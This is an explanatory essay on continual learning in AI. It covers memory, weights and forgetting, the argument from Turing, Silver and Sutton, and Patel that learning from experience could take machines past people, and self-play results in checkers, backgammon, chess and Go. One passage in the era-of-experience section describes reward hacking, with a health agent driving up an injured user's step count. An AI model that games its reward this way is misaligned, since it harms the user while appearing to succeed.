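# Continual Learning from Interaction and Whether It Would Let AI Surpass People

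## What counts as learning continually from interaction

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from new experience throughout its working life, while keeping the earlier abilities that are still useful. People do this routinely. By her second year, a new accountant no longer makes the mistakes she made in her first month, and she can still do arithmetic. Most AI systems work differently, starting with how engineers build them.

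Modern AI systems are built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, may have many billions of weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples or tasks, measures how far the results fall short, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. During deployment, when the model does real work for users, it is usually frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same however many conversations it has.

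Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her firm's financial year ends in March, not December. The correction stays in the context, the text that the model receives as input for each reply, so later answers in that conversation can take account of it. A new conversation starts with a new context, and the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that the model then has no recollection of the earlier exchange unless the system kept notes. ChatGPT, for example, can draw on saved memories and past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, though a temporary chat neither creates nor updates memories. The correction could reach the model's weights only through a later training run. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, but by default it does not train on content from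 business, enterprise or education workspaces.

### Kinds of learning

Using the correction within the same conversation is in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the current input while the weights stay fixed. External memory carries information across conversations by storing notes, records or reusable procedures outside the weights and reading some of them back into later inputs. The harness is the software around the model that manages this memory, supplies tools and carries out the model's actions. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a test of such systems, includes three arrangements. One keeps the whole history in the input, one has the model rewrite a notepad at every turn, and one extracts memories automatically and fetches the ten most relevant at each step.

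In online learning, a system repeatedly makes a prediction or takes an action, gets feedback and updates itself as data arrive. The usual aim is to keep total error over the stream low, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), in which Haoyu Zhao and colleagues introduce a benchmark for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps). A system can achieve this by adapting to current data even if it forgets what it learned earlier, but continual learning also requires it to retain that knowledge.

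Manufacturing is one example of why the addition matters. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while older ones stayed in use, and the machines generated too much sensor data to store it all and retrain from scratch each time. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with baselines that included online learning methods and separate models for each configuration.

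Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they are followed by higher reward, a numerical score. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in terms of an agent, which chooses its next action based on its past actions and observations, and an environment, which returns the observations. The designer looks for the agent that performs best. This setup doesn't require an agent to keep learning forever, so one that has mastered Go, for example, can stop.

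Abel and colleagues describe any agent as if it were switching, as its history grows, among a set of simpler base agents. They call a reinforcement learning problem continual if none of the best agents ever settles on one base agent for good. The definition is precise, but it leaves the choice of base agents open, because they prove that every agent fits infinitely many such descriptions. Whether a system counts as learning can therefore depend on where one draws the boundary of the base agent. For example, a frozen language model with a notepad switches whenever its notes change if each base agent is the model plus one fixed page of notes, but it never switches if the base agent is the model together with its note-taking software.

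Researchers long counted only changes to a model's weights as continual learning. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant experiment, in which researchers split a classification dataset into tasks with different classes and train a model on one task at a time, without access to the other tasks' data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that such work assumes that learning happens before deployment, that its results are stored in the weights, and that it proceeds by small computed corrections to those weights using data from elsewhere. All three assumptions hold less strictly for language models and agents, so a useful definition has to cover notes as well as weights.

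### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* puts both into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weights after $n$ updates, and $s_n$ is everything the learner has stored outside them. The new experience, $e_n$, may include actions, their results, feedback, or examples that someone else supplied. The update operator $U_n$ takes $\theta_n$, $s_n$, and $e_n$ and returns updated weights and an updated store.

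In the accountant's case, $e_n$ contains the correction about March. If the chatbot saves a note, $s$ changes but $\theta$ does not. If the company later trains on the conversation, $\theta$ changes. If neither happens, $\theta$ and $s$ both stay the same, however good the reply was. The table applies the rule to each kind of learning.

| Kind of learning | Weights $\theta$ | Stored state $s$ |
|---|---|---|
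| Reinforcement learning and other weight training | Change | May hold old examples for reuse |
| In-context learning | Stay fixed | Changes only if something carries the context forward |
| External memory, including saved skills | Stay fixed | Changes |
| Test-time training, which optimises on inputs met during use | May change | May change instead, as adaptive memory |
| Longer reasoning about a single question | Stay fixed | Stays fixed unless the system saves the result |
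| Online learning | May change | May change |

The row for in-context learning leaves out a disagreement. *Panini* (2026) classes in-context learning as a form of continual learning that leaves the weights unchanged. *Continual Learning Exam* is stricter, saying that in-context learning supports continual learning when relevant experience is kept and returns in later contexts. The stricter reading fits the idea of a working life better. Hou and colleagues make a similar distinction for anything that happens while a model is in use. Searching harder for an answer improves that answer but usually leaves the system unchanged, whereas learning stores something that can influence later behaviour.

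### Own experience, retention and efficiency

Discussions of continual learning often conflate three properties: learning from one's own actions, retaining what one has learned, and learning efficiently. A system can have one of these without the others.

The update rule does not specify where experience comes from. The Bosch models learned from machines' sensor data, while a program that plays itself at Go learns from moves it chose. Only the Go program learns from the consequences of its own decisions, including its mistakes. Engineers call experience "on-policy data" when it comes from the same version of the model that they are training on it.

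Retention needs a measurement of its own. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), the experimenters take a system through $K$ stages and can test it on every stage's material after each one. Writing $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on stage $j$ after training on stage $i$, they compute backward transfer, $B$. For every stage before the last, they take the accuracy at the end of the whole sequence and subtract the accuracy just after the system learned that stage; then they average the differences:

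$$B = \operatorname{mean}_{j<K}\,(R_{K,j} - R_{j,j})$$

If a system scored 80% on a task just after learning it and 50% at the end, that task would contribute minus 30 points to the average. A negative average indicates catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Such losses can happen even when the weights don't change. GEPA, one method in the comparison, rewrites only a model's instructions. It gained almost 40% on questions about finance, then lost nearly all of that gain after a stage on biology.

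A system should not retain everything it learns, because some of it, such as last year's tax rate, goes out of date. Mitchell and colleagues make a related point with a robot that pushes boxes whose hidden contents shift their balance. Some forgetting is desirable where the robot's old behaviour was based on sparse data and fitted poorly. This is why the definition refers to keeping *useful* abilities.

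Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of experience. A system could learn from its own actions and retain everything it learned, yet still need thousands of attempts where a person needs three. Past learning should make a learner more efficient, as when a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that current language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning, and that scale and broad initial training have already reduced forgetting substantially. Efficiency can also decline, because a network can become less able to learn new things after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity.

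### Recursive self-improvement

Continual learning makes a system better at its tasks, while recursive self-improvement makes it better at improving by changing $U$, the procedure in the update rule that turns experience into a new learner. An agent that notes a client's March year-end has learned a fact about that client. If the agent also revises how it decides what to note and how it checks its notes, and the revision makes later learning better, it has improved its learning process. *Continual Learning Exam* draws this distinction and adds that online learning, test-time training and the reuse of past cases can all run on a fixed learning procedure. A system could therefore keep learning for decades without any recursive self-improvement.

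A system that changes itself does not necessarily do either. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, in which a model with 27 billion weights examined and edited some of those weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The work had not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Whatever the size of the gain, the experiment demonstrates neither, because every session began from the original weights, so no gain built on another, and a higher mathematics score is not evidence of a better method for making edits.

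### Five hard cases

As a working test, a system learns continually from interaction if experience changes its weights or stored state, the change persists and improves later work, and the system keeps its useful earlier abilities as it continues to learn.

**A chatbot that saves notes about its user** counts as learning continually from interaction, but only in a narrow way. Its stored state changes, the change outlasts the conversation, and later answers can improve. OpenAI gives the example of dietary preferences that refine a restaurant search. The model itself doesn't change, but requiring that would also rule out a frozen agent that builds up a library of working procedures, which plainly gets better at its job. The chatbot's learning is narrow because its notes are about the user. Knowing that a user is vegetarian helps it serve that user but doesn't make it better at accounting. *Continual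 Learning Exam* warns that persistent state does not establish that an agent becomes more capable.

Whether **a model that its maker retrains every few months on user data** learns continually depends on what one counts as the learner. A single released version does not qualify, because it is frozen and repeats its mistakes until the next one replaces it. The series of versions can learn continually if each keeps what was useful in its predecessor. Hou and colleagues treat successive revisions of deployed models as a continual-learning problem because every round of training risks eroding what earlier rounds established. The series learns slowly, and much of its update operator consists of people who choose the data and decide when to train.

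**A recommender that updates within minutes** is the purest online learner of the five. Recommenders choose which videos, products or advertisements to show, and they learn from what users do next. *Monolith* (2022) describes the basic loop, in which user actions stream into a training system that adjusts the weights and sends the changed ones to the servers that answer requests. The recommender in *Gryphon-v2* (2026) updates every ten minutes and typically runs on weights that reflect events less than an hour old. *TAGR* (2026) reports continual training in Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves more than 400 million people a day. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) writes the process in nearly the same form as the update rule, combining an old checkpoint with a new batch of interactions to produce a new checkpoint.

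However, fast updates show only that a model's weights are current. A recommender that follows this week's clicks but loses last December's shopping patterns is learning online without retaining what it learned. It would count as a continual learner if it still did well when old patterns recurred, but only for one narrow job.

**A Go program that learns by self-play and is then frozen** does not count as learning continually from interaction. It learned from its own actions during training, but in deployment it finishes its thousandth match with the same weights and stored state as its first. This may not matter in Go, because the rules never change and a good enough strategy stays good. A frozen tax adviser would become outdated as tax law changed. The test is whether a program keeps learning, so one that beats every human player can still fail it.

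**An agent that adapts within one long session and then forgets** also fails, however well it learns during the session. It may discover that a database rejects a certain date format and stop using it, then repeat the error the next morning. *Cortex* (2026) calls this a memory failure because the model can use information while it is in the context but loses the benefit once that information is gone. Changing the weights is not enough if the changes don't persist. In-place TTT, a method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, adjusts weights for each input and resets them before the next, so nothing accumulates.

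This last verdict is the most open to dispute, because it depends on where a session ends. If a single session could last a whole career, adapting within it would be continual learning. Current contexts are too short for that. Hou and colleagues note that even windows of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) have a hard limit, and that models use their contents unevenly. An agent that works for years therefore has to move what it learns into notes or weights before the context runs out.

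## The argument that a machine that keeps learning would outperform people

A system can meet the definition of continual learning, as the chatbot that saves notes does, and still be bad at its job. The claim that continual learning would carry machines past people therefore needs an argument of its own. Set out in full, it has six premises:

1. Skill at a task rises with practice and feedback.
2. A machine can learn from its own experience.
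3. It can go on learning without losing the useful things it already knew.
4. Usable feedback exists for the tasks that matter.
5. A machine can practise without rest and faster than people, and it can pool what its copies learn.
6. Learning from experience, unlike imitating human data, sets no ceiling at human level.

*Conclusion:* a machine that keeps learning will surpass people at those tasks.

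According to premises 1 to 4, a machine can improve over a working life, as a person does. By premise 5, it would gather more experience than any person could, and by premise 6, it could keep improving past the point where people stop.

Even if all six are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a machine that isn't limited to human level could still level off below it. Suppose a machine's score on its $n$th attempt at a task is $90 - 40/n$. It scores 50 on the first attempt, 86 on the tenth and 89.6 on the hundredth, and it keeps improving forever but never reaches 90. If the best person scores 95, the machine will never catch up, however much it practises. Vague feedback or a network too small for the task could flatten a learning curve in this way. The argument therefore also requires the curve to cross the best human level before it flattens, and within a realistic amount of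 time.

### Early learning machines

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in February 1947, in a lecture on a computer he had designed. Jack Copeland reprints the lecture in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection he edited, and calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

Turing answered the objection that computers can only do what their instructions tell them by asking his audience to imagine a machine that could occasionally change its own instructions. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still be producing the results its makers wanted, and much more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt a lot from his master and then added much more by his own work. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he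 said, but he conceded that letting a machine change its instructions provides a mechanism for this without getting us very far.

He also said that no person adds very much to the body of knowledge, and asked why anyone should expect more of a machine. He thought the machine would need contact with people to adapt to their standards. Chess seemed a suitable place to start, because the opponent's moves provide that contact automatically.

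Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing estimated that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, if none of their work had to be discarded. It seemed quicker to him to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. Events shortly before a reward would become more likely to recur, and events shortly before a punishment less likely, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

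He then pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, their number limits how much information the pupil can receive. His example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text and being hit for every wrong guess. Its first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 letters and spaces. If the pupil treats all 26 letters and the space as equally likely, it takes $33 \times \log_2 27$, or about 157, yes-or-no answers to identify the line. Knowing some English would reduce the number, but a teacher who can speak could just recite the line. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel that carried instructions in a language. This matters for premise 4 because the available feedback may carry too little information to be usable.

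In a talk from about 1951, which the 2004 collection also reprints, Turing sketched a design that resembles the external memory of today's agents. The machine keeps a chronological list of every statement it has heard or made and every move it has played. It uses "indexes of experiences" to find past situations like the present one, check what it chose then and how that turned out, and choose accordingly. The complete record makes retention easy, whereas a neural network that stores everything it learns in the same weights may not retain what it learned earlier.

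The talk ends with an early form of premise 5. Turing thought that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He raised this consequence "for the sake of argument" and did not estimate how much the conversations would help.

### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, gives the fullest modern version of this argument. Silver is the researcher behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that mastered Go and other board games. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a commentary on the paper, he has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on the same idea. Sutton has worked on reinforcement learning since the 1980s and helped found the field.

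Silver and Sutton begin with premise 6. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text and examples, and then from human preferences. Silver and Sutton accept that this produces competence at many tasks, but they think it probably cannot take a system past people in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. They argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that it doesn't contain theorems nobody has discovered yet. Further progress, in their view, needs data that improves as the agent does. A fixed procedure for generating artificial examples would soon fall behind, but data from the agent's own interactions keeps improving because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never sees.

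Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated about a hundred million more by working with the checker, or about a thousand for every human one. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof shows that a system can learn from far more experience than human data when a checker can reliably judge every attempt, but few occupations have such a checker.

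The paper describes four ways in which future agents would differ from language models that mostly answer questions.

An agent in Silver and Sutton's scheme would have a single stream of actions and observations lasting months or years, rather than separate conversations. A health agent might follow a user's sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjust its advice to the trends. A long stream also lets an agent accept a loss now for a gain later. A language tutor could set exercises that lower a student's marks this week but raise her exam result in June.

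An agent that keeps learning would act in the world as well as exchange text with a user. It would run code, call other programs and operate a computer through the same interface that people use. It could also read environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Conversation alone lets an agent find out how people react to its suggestions, but acting also lets it find out whether they work.

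**Rewards grounded in outcomes.** Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an agent's action without seeing its consequences. Let $H(a)$ be the score that an expert gives action $a$ in advance, and let $\mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$ be the average result of actually taking it. The two kinds of training push an agent towards different choices:

$$a_{\text{judged}} = \arg\max_a H(a), \qquad a_{\text{grounded}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

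One of their examples is a cake recipe. Suppose an expert gives a familiar recipe 8 out of 10 and a strange one 5, while the people who eat the cakes give them 7 and 9. An agent trained on the expert's scores will settle on the familiar recipe, however long it trains, while one trained on the eaters' scores will settle on the strange recipe, provided that it bakes it at least once. Both sets of scores come from people, but only the eaters are reporting a consequence. Learning from prejudgement therefore puts a ceiling on an agent, because it cannot discover a strategy that its judges underrate.

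The world offers plenty of measurable outcomes, including costs, exam results, sales and energy use, but no single one captures what a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a scheme with two levels. A neural network with settings $\phi$ combines signals from the user and the environment into a reward, $r_\phi$. At the lower level, the agent learns the way of acting, $\pi_\phi$, that earns the most of this reward. At the upper level, the scheme adjusts $\phi$ to raise users' satisfaction, $F$:

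$$\max_\phi F(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(t)\Big]$$

For a user who wants to get fitter, $r_\phi$ might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of practice. But *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a reply to the paper, points out that the sketch leaves open which observations should count, which should win when two conflict, and what stops the agent from exploiting the reward. An agent that drives up the step count of a user with an injured knee is reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Abundant signals are therefore not enough to establish premise 4.

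An agent that plans from experience would build a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, including the reward. Before recommending a gym, a health agent could predict the effect on the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct its model using the measured results. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained only to reason as people do would inherit their mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past both ways of thinking by experimenting. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, which is the most speculative part of the proposal. Their example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems quite differently from mathematicians.

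The paper contains much less support for premise 3. A stream that lasts for years is useful only if the agent keeps what it learned in earlier years, and Silver and Sutton simply state that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Two months after the paper appeared, Sutton told an audience in Singapore that most existing algorithms still cannot learn continually, according to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report of the lecture by its host university, NUS. He expected super-intelligent agents to take several decades. In the paper, Silver and Sutton call the transition to the era of experience imminent, which is compatible with Sutton's forecast if super-intelligent agents arrive decades after the era begins.

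Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That is a founder's forecast and doesn't establish that forgetting can be cured. The pair's "big world hypothesis" explains why learning should never stop. If the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, an agent's understanding of it is always approximate and needs constant updating.

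Silver and Sutton also place a limit on premise 5. An AI system can gain experience of the physical world only as fast as events there unfold. A drug still has to go through trials, even if an AI system helped to design it, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow self-improvement.

### What language carries

*Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that future agents will learn from long streams of interaction, but argues that experience includes much more than reward. A failed test shows that something is wrong with a program, an error message may show where, and a colleague may explain why the approach was mistaken and which other cases it affects. A single reward number leaves out most of this information.

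The reply also objects that people learn from others, by asking questions, copying demonstrations and using concepts that earlier generations worked out. A physicist whose experiment overturns a theory relies on mathematics and instruments that other people invented. The experiments in Silver and Sutton's history of physics also depended on inherited knowledge. Even an agent more intelligent than any person would gain from reading about events it did not witness.

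This is a good objection to the idea that experience can *replace* human data. Silver and Sutton partly concede it in a footnote, writing that experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog learns entirely from experience, but its interactions with people are part of that experience. AlphaProof also began with human proofs.

The objection is much weaker against the claim that learning from experience is not limited to human level. The limit comes from using human judgement as the final test, and an agent can use human language as information without using it as the test. An agent looking for a stronger alloy could go beyond what people already know by reading every published paper on metals and then measuring which alloy is strongest.

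A system that learns by imitating people can also outperform any one of them, because the limit on imitation is closer to what people know collectively than to what one expert can do. Suppose three advisers each answer 70% of questions correctly and err independently. A system that follows the majority is right 78.4% of the time ($0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3$), so it beats every adviser it copies without any experience of its own. Real people often make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

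Language also lets people learn from a machine's discoveries once they become public, so the human standard that machines have to beat may rise. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero's new strategies changed how people play chess and Go. Turing expected intellectuals to have plenty to do in keeping up with the standard set by machines.

Premise 6 therefore holds in a narrower form. A system that learns from outcomes can surpass the best human judgement at a task, as long as the outcomes are informative and the system can build on what people have already discovered.

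### One worker with many copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, came to the argument by trying to use language models to help produce the show. After more than a hundred hours, he found that they did not improve with practice as his human editors did. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) treats this as a reason to expect slower progress in the next few years and much faster progress once someone solves this problem.

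Patel's reasoning depends on premise 5, especially the idea that copies of a model can pool what they learn. These copies would spread through the economy, each learning a different job by doing it. Human workers can pass on only part of what they learn, but the copies could "amalgamate their learnings", so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thinks such a system might quite rapidly become a superintelligence in practical terms, without further progress in algorithms. He distinguishes this from a scenario in which models design ever smarter successors.

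In terms of the update rule, the procedure $U$ stays as it is while the experience it receives grows. With $m$ copies at work, each update draws on

$$e_n = \big(e_n^{(1)}, e_n^{(2)}, \ldots, e_n^{(m)}\big)$$

where $e_n^{(i)}$ is what copy $i$ has been through since the last update. One copy may have closed a company's accounts while another drafted a contract, and both lessons go into the same learner.

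Pooling of this kind would make a system superhuman in breadth almost by definition. A model that matched a competent worker in every office job would have a wider range of skills than any living person, even if it were no better at accounting than a good accountant. It would outperform that accountant only if premise 6 held or if it benefited from combining experience from different jobs. For example, it might spot a problem in a client's accounts because another copy had worked in the client's industry.

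The phrase "without any further algorithmic progress" applies only after someone has found a way for models to learn on the job as people do. When Patel wrote the essay, he saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models, and he gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. He expected flawed early versions well before that. Pooling also makes premise 3 harder to satisfy, because one learner would have to absorb thousands of unrelated jobs without lessons from one damaging its skill at another. The gains would also come more slowly if each lesson took a lot of computation to absorb.

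### A weak and a strong conclusion

The three versions put their weight on different premises.

| Premise | Turing | Silver and Sutton | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Practice and feedback raise skill | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. Machines learn from their own experience | Needed; the machine alters its own instructions | Needed; the core of the proposal | Needed; largely missing in 2025 |
| 3. Learning continues without loss | Needed; a complete record provides it | Needed for long streams; the paper assumes it | Needed across every job at once |
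| 4. Usable feedback exists | Needed; a teacher gives rewards and speaks | Needed; the environment supplies signals | Needed from ordinary work |
| 5. Practice is tireless, fast and pooled | Helpful; machines converse and do not die | Helpful, but the physical world limits speed | Essential, above all pooling |
| 6. No ceiling at human level | Needed to outstrip people | Essential | Needed to beat specialists, but not for breadth |

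The argument also needs stronger premises to show that a machine will surpass people at nearly all work than to show that it will surpass them at one task with clear feedback. The phrase "those tasks" in the conclusion could mean either.

The weak conclusion is easy to establish. Choosing a task with clear feedback satisfies premise 4. If the task never changes, premise 3 hardly matters, since a program that has stopped learning can still do it. A single machine may be enough, so pooling is optional. Programs that learned backgammon and Go by playing against themselves have already confirmed the weak conclusion.

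The strong conclusion requires premise 4 to hold even where results are late, rare or ambiguous. An accountant learns almost at once whether a set of books balances, but if she advises a client to open a second shop, she may wait years for the result and will never see what would have happened had the client not opened it. Practice may not make her, or a machine, much better at giving such advice. The strong conclusion also makes premise 3 more demanding, because the system has to retain skills from thousands of kinds of work. A company could avoid some of that difficulty by training a separate system for each job, but it would lose much of the pooling that Patel's version depends on.

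Outperforming people at many individual tasks does not show that a machine would outperform them at every task, because researchers tend to begin with tasks that are easy to score. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward but not open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They expect agents that act in the world and learn from flexible rewards to overcome this limitation. They predict abilities beyond those of any person "in many domains", which is a stronger claim than superiority at some tasks but a weaker one than superiority at all of them.

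The field has made some progress in that direction since they wrote. *Experience Is More Than Reward* credits agents' ability to work through long tasks to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result of each attempt. With this method, the weak conclusion could come to apply to any work for which someone can write a reliable check. Software that must pass tests is a likely example, but nobody has an equivalent check for the advice about the second shop.

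## Games and simulators, where learning from experience has already passed human level

Board games have a reliable check of success that most work lacks, because the rules determine who won. Researchers have therefore used games since the 1950s to study whether a machine can learn from its own experience (premise 2) and whether such learning can take it past people (premise 6). The best-known results are still the clearest cases of programs that started with little more than the rules and came to match or beat the best players.

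### How a program learns from its own games

In self-play, one program plays both sides. It estimates how likely each side is to win from any position, and chooses moves that lead to positions with good estimates. These estimates start out random, so the first games are random too. After each game, the program scores the result, adjusts its estimates of the positions that came up, and plays again.

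Adjusting the estimates is the difficult step. A backgammon game between people usually takes 50 or 60 moves, and the result alone doesn't reveal which of them were good. Temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that Sutton named, compares each estimate with the one that follows it. If a program gives White a 50% chance of winning and then a 70% chance one move later, the earlier estimate was probably too low. Let $V(s_t)$ be the estimate for the position at step $t$, and let $\alpha$ be a small number that sets the size of each correction. The simplest update is

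$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, position A has an estimate of 0.50, and the next move leads to position B, with an estimate of 0.70. The difference is 0.20 and a tenth of it is 0.02, so the estimate for A rises to 0.52. The last position of a game has no later estimate, so the actual result takes its place. If that position has an estimate of 0.90 and White wins, the result counts as 1 and the estimate rises to 0.91. Over many games, information about results spreads backwards from the endings to the openings.

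A refinement speeds this up by also passing part of each correction to earlier positions. Suppose the game goes from B to position C, which has an estimate of 0.60. The difference is −0.10, so B falls by 0.01, from 0.70 to 0.69. If a setting called $\lambda$ is 0.7, A receives 70% of that correction, or −0.007, and falls from 0.52 to 0.513.

Backgammon has more than $10^{20}$ possible positions, far too many to list in a table. A neural network can produce the estimates instead, and the update then changes its weights, $w$:

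$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at step $t$, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how much each weight affects the estimate for position $k$. All positions share the same weights, so correcting one estimate also shifts the estimates for similar positions, including ones that have never come up.

### Checkers, backgammon, chess and Go

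*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. For learning, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha changed its scoring formula as it played, while Beta kept one formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula, so Alpha's opponent improved along with it. Samuel treated three losses as a sign that Alpha's formula was changing in the wrong direction, and had the program set the formula's largest weight to zero. Alpha learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it reached after playing on and looking ahead, which closely resembles the temporal-difference update.

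Samuel's checkers program played extremely badly in the first seven of 28 test games. Amateurs who faced it after about twenty games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it seemed better than an average player. Samuel concluded that a program could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. His 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay masters.

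*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes two neural networks for backgammon that let us compare learning by imitation with learning from experience. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games, played at a strong intermediate level, and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned by temporal differences from games against itself. In an early experiment, a small network given only the checker positions matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games of self-play. Tesauro then added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, and TD-Gammon far surpassed it. Both networks had those features, so they can't explain the gap, though the amount of practice may explain part of it.

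TD-Gammon's results against leading players improved with each version. The first lost by 13 points over 51 games in 1991, the second by 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 by 1 point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games, and the program lost to the world champion by 8 points over 100 games in 1998. On match results alone, TD-Gammon came very close to the best people without clearly passing them. The matches were short for a game with dice, so luck could have affected the results.

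There is better evidence that TD-Gammon passed human *knowledge*. For about thirty years, experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. A few leading players tried that move and did well in tournaments, and soon slotting had virtually disappeared. A network that imitated the experts of the 1980s would have learned to slot. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, examined dozens of the program's games and judged that it handled complex positions far better than he did, though he could still beat it on small technical points.

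AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, went well past human level. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network with two outputs, a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a predicted result $v$. Before each training move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 800 simulated continuations. The search produces a better list of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often it tried each move. After the game, whose result $z$ is −1, 0 or +1, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

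$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and training raises the prediction. If the network gave a move a 10% probability but the search spent 60% of its effort on it, the second term pushes that probability towards 60%. The last term discourages large weights. The network gradually learns to estimate immediately what the search had to calculate, so each later search starts from better estimates. AlphaZero compares every prediction with the final result, whereas TD-Gammon compared each one mostly with the next prediction.

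AlphaZero played 44 million games in its 2017 chess run. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero had the experience of about 240 such careers. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a longer evaluation in *Science*, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in which each program had three hours per game. The table shows its results beside the earlier ones.

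| Program | Practice | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | 8 to 10 hours | Amateurs | Better than average, below masters |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1.5 million games | Bill Robertie | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, a champion program | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion program | Won 91.2% of games |
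| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero's opponents in these matches were programs that were already stronger than people. Chess computers had beaten a world champion in 1997 and kept improving for two decades. In Go, after 30 hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which had learned partly from human games. The result was not luck, since separate training runs reached similar strength.

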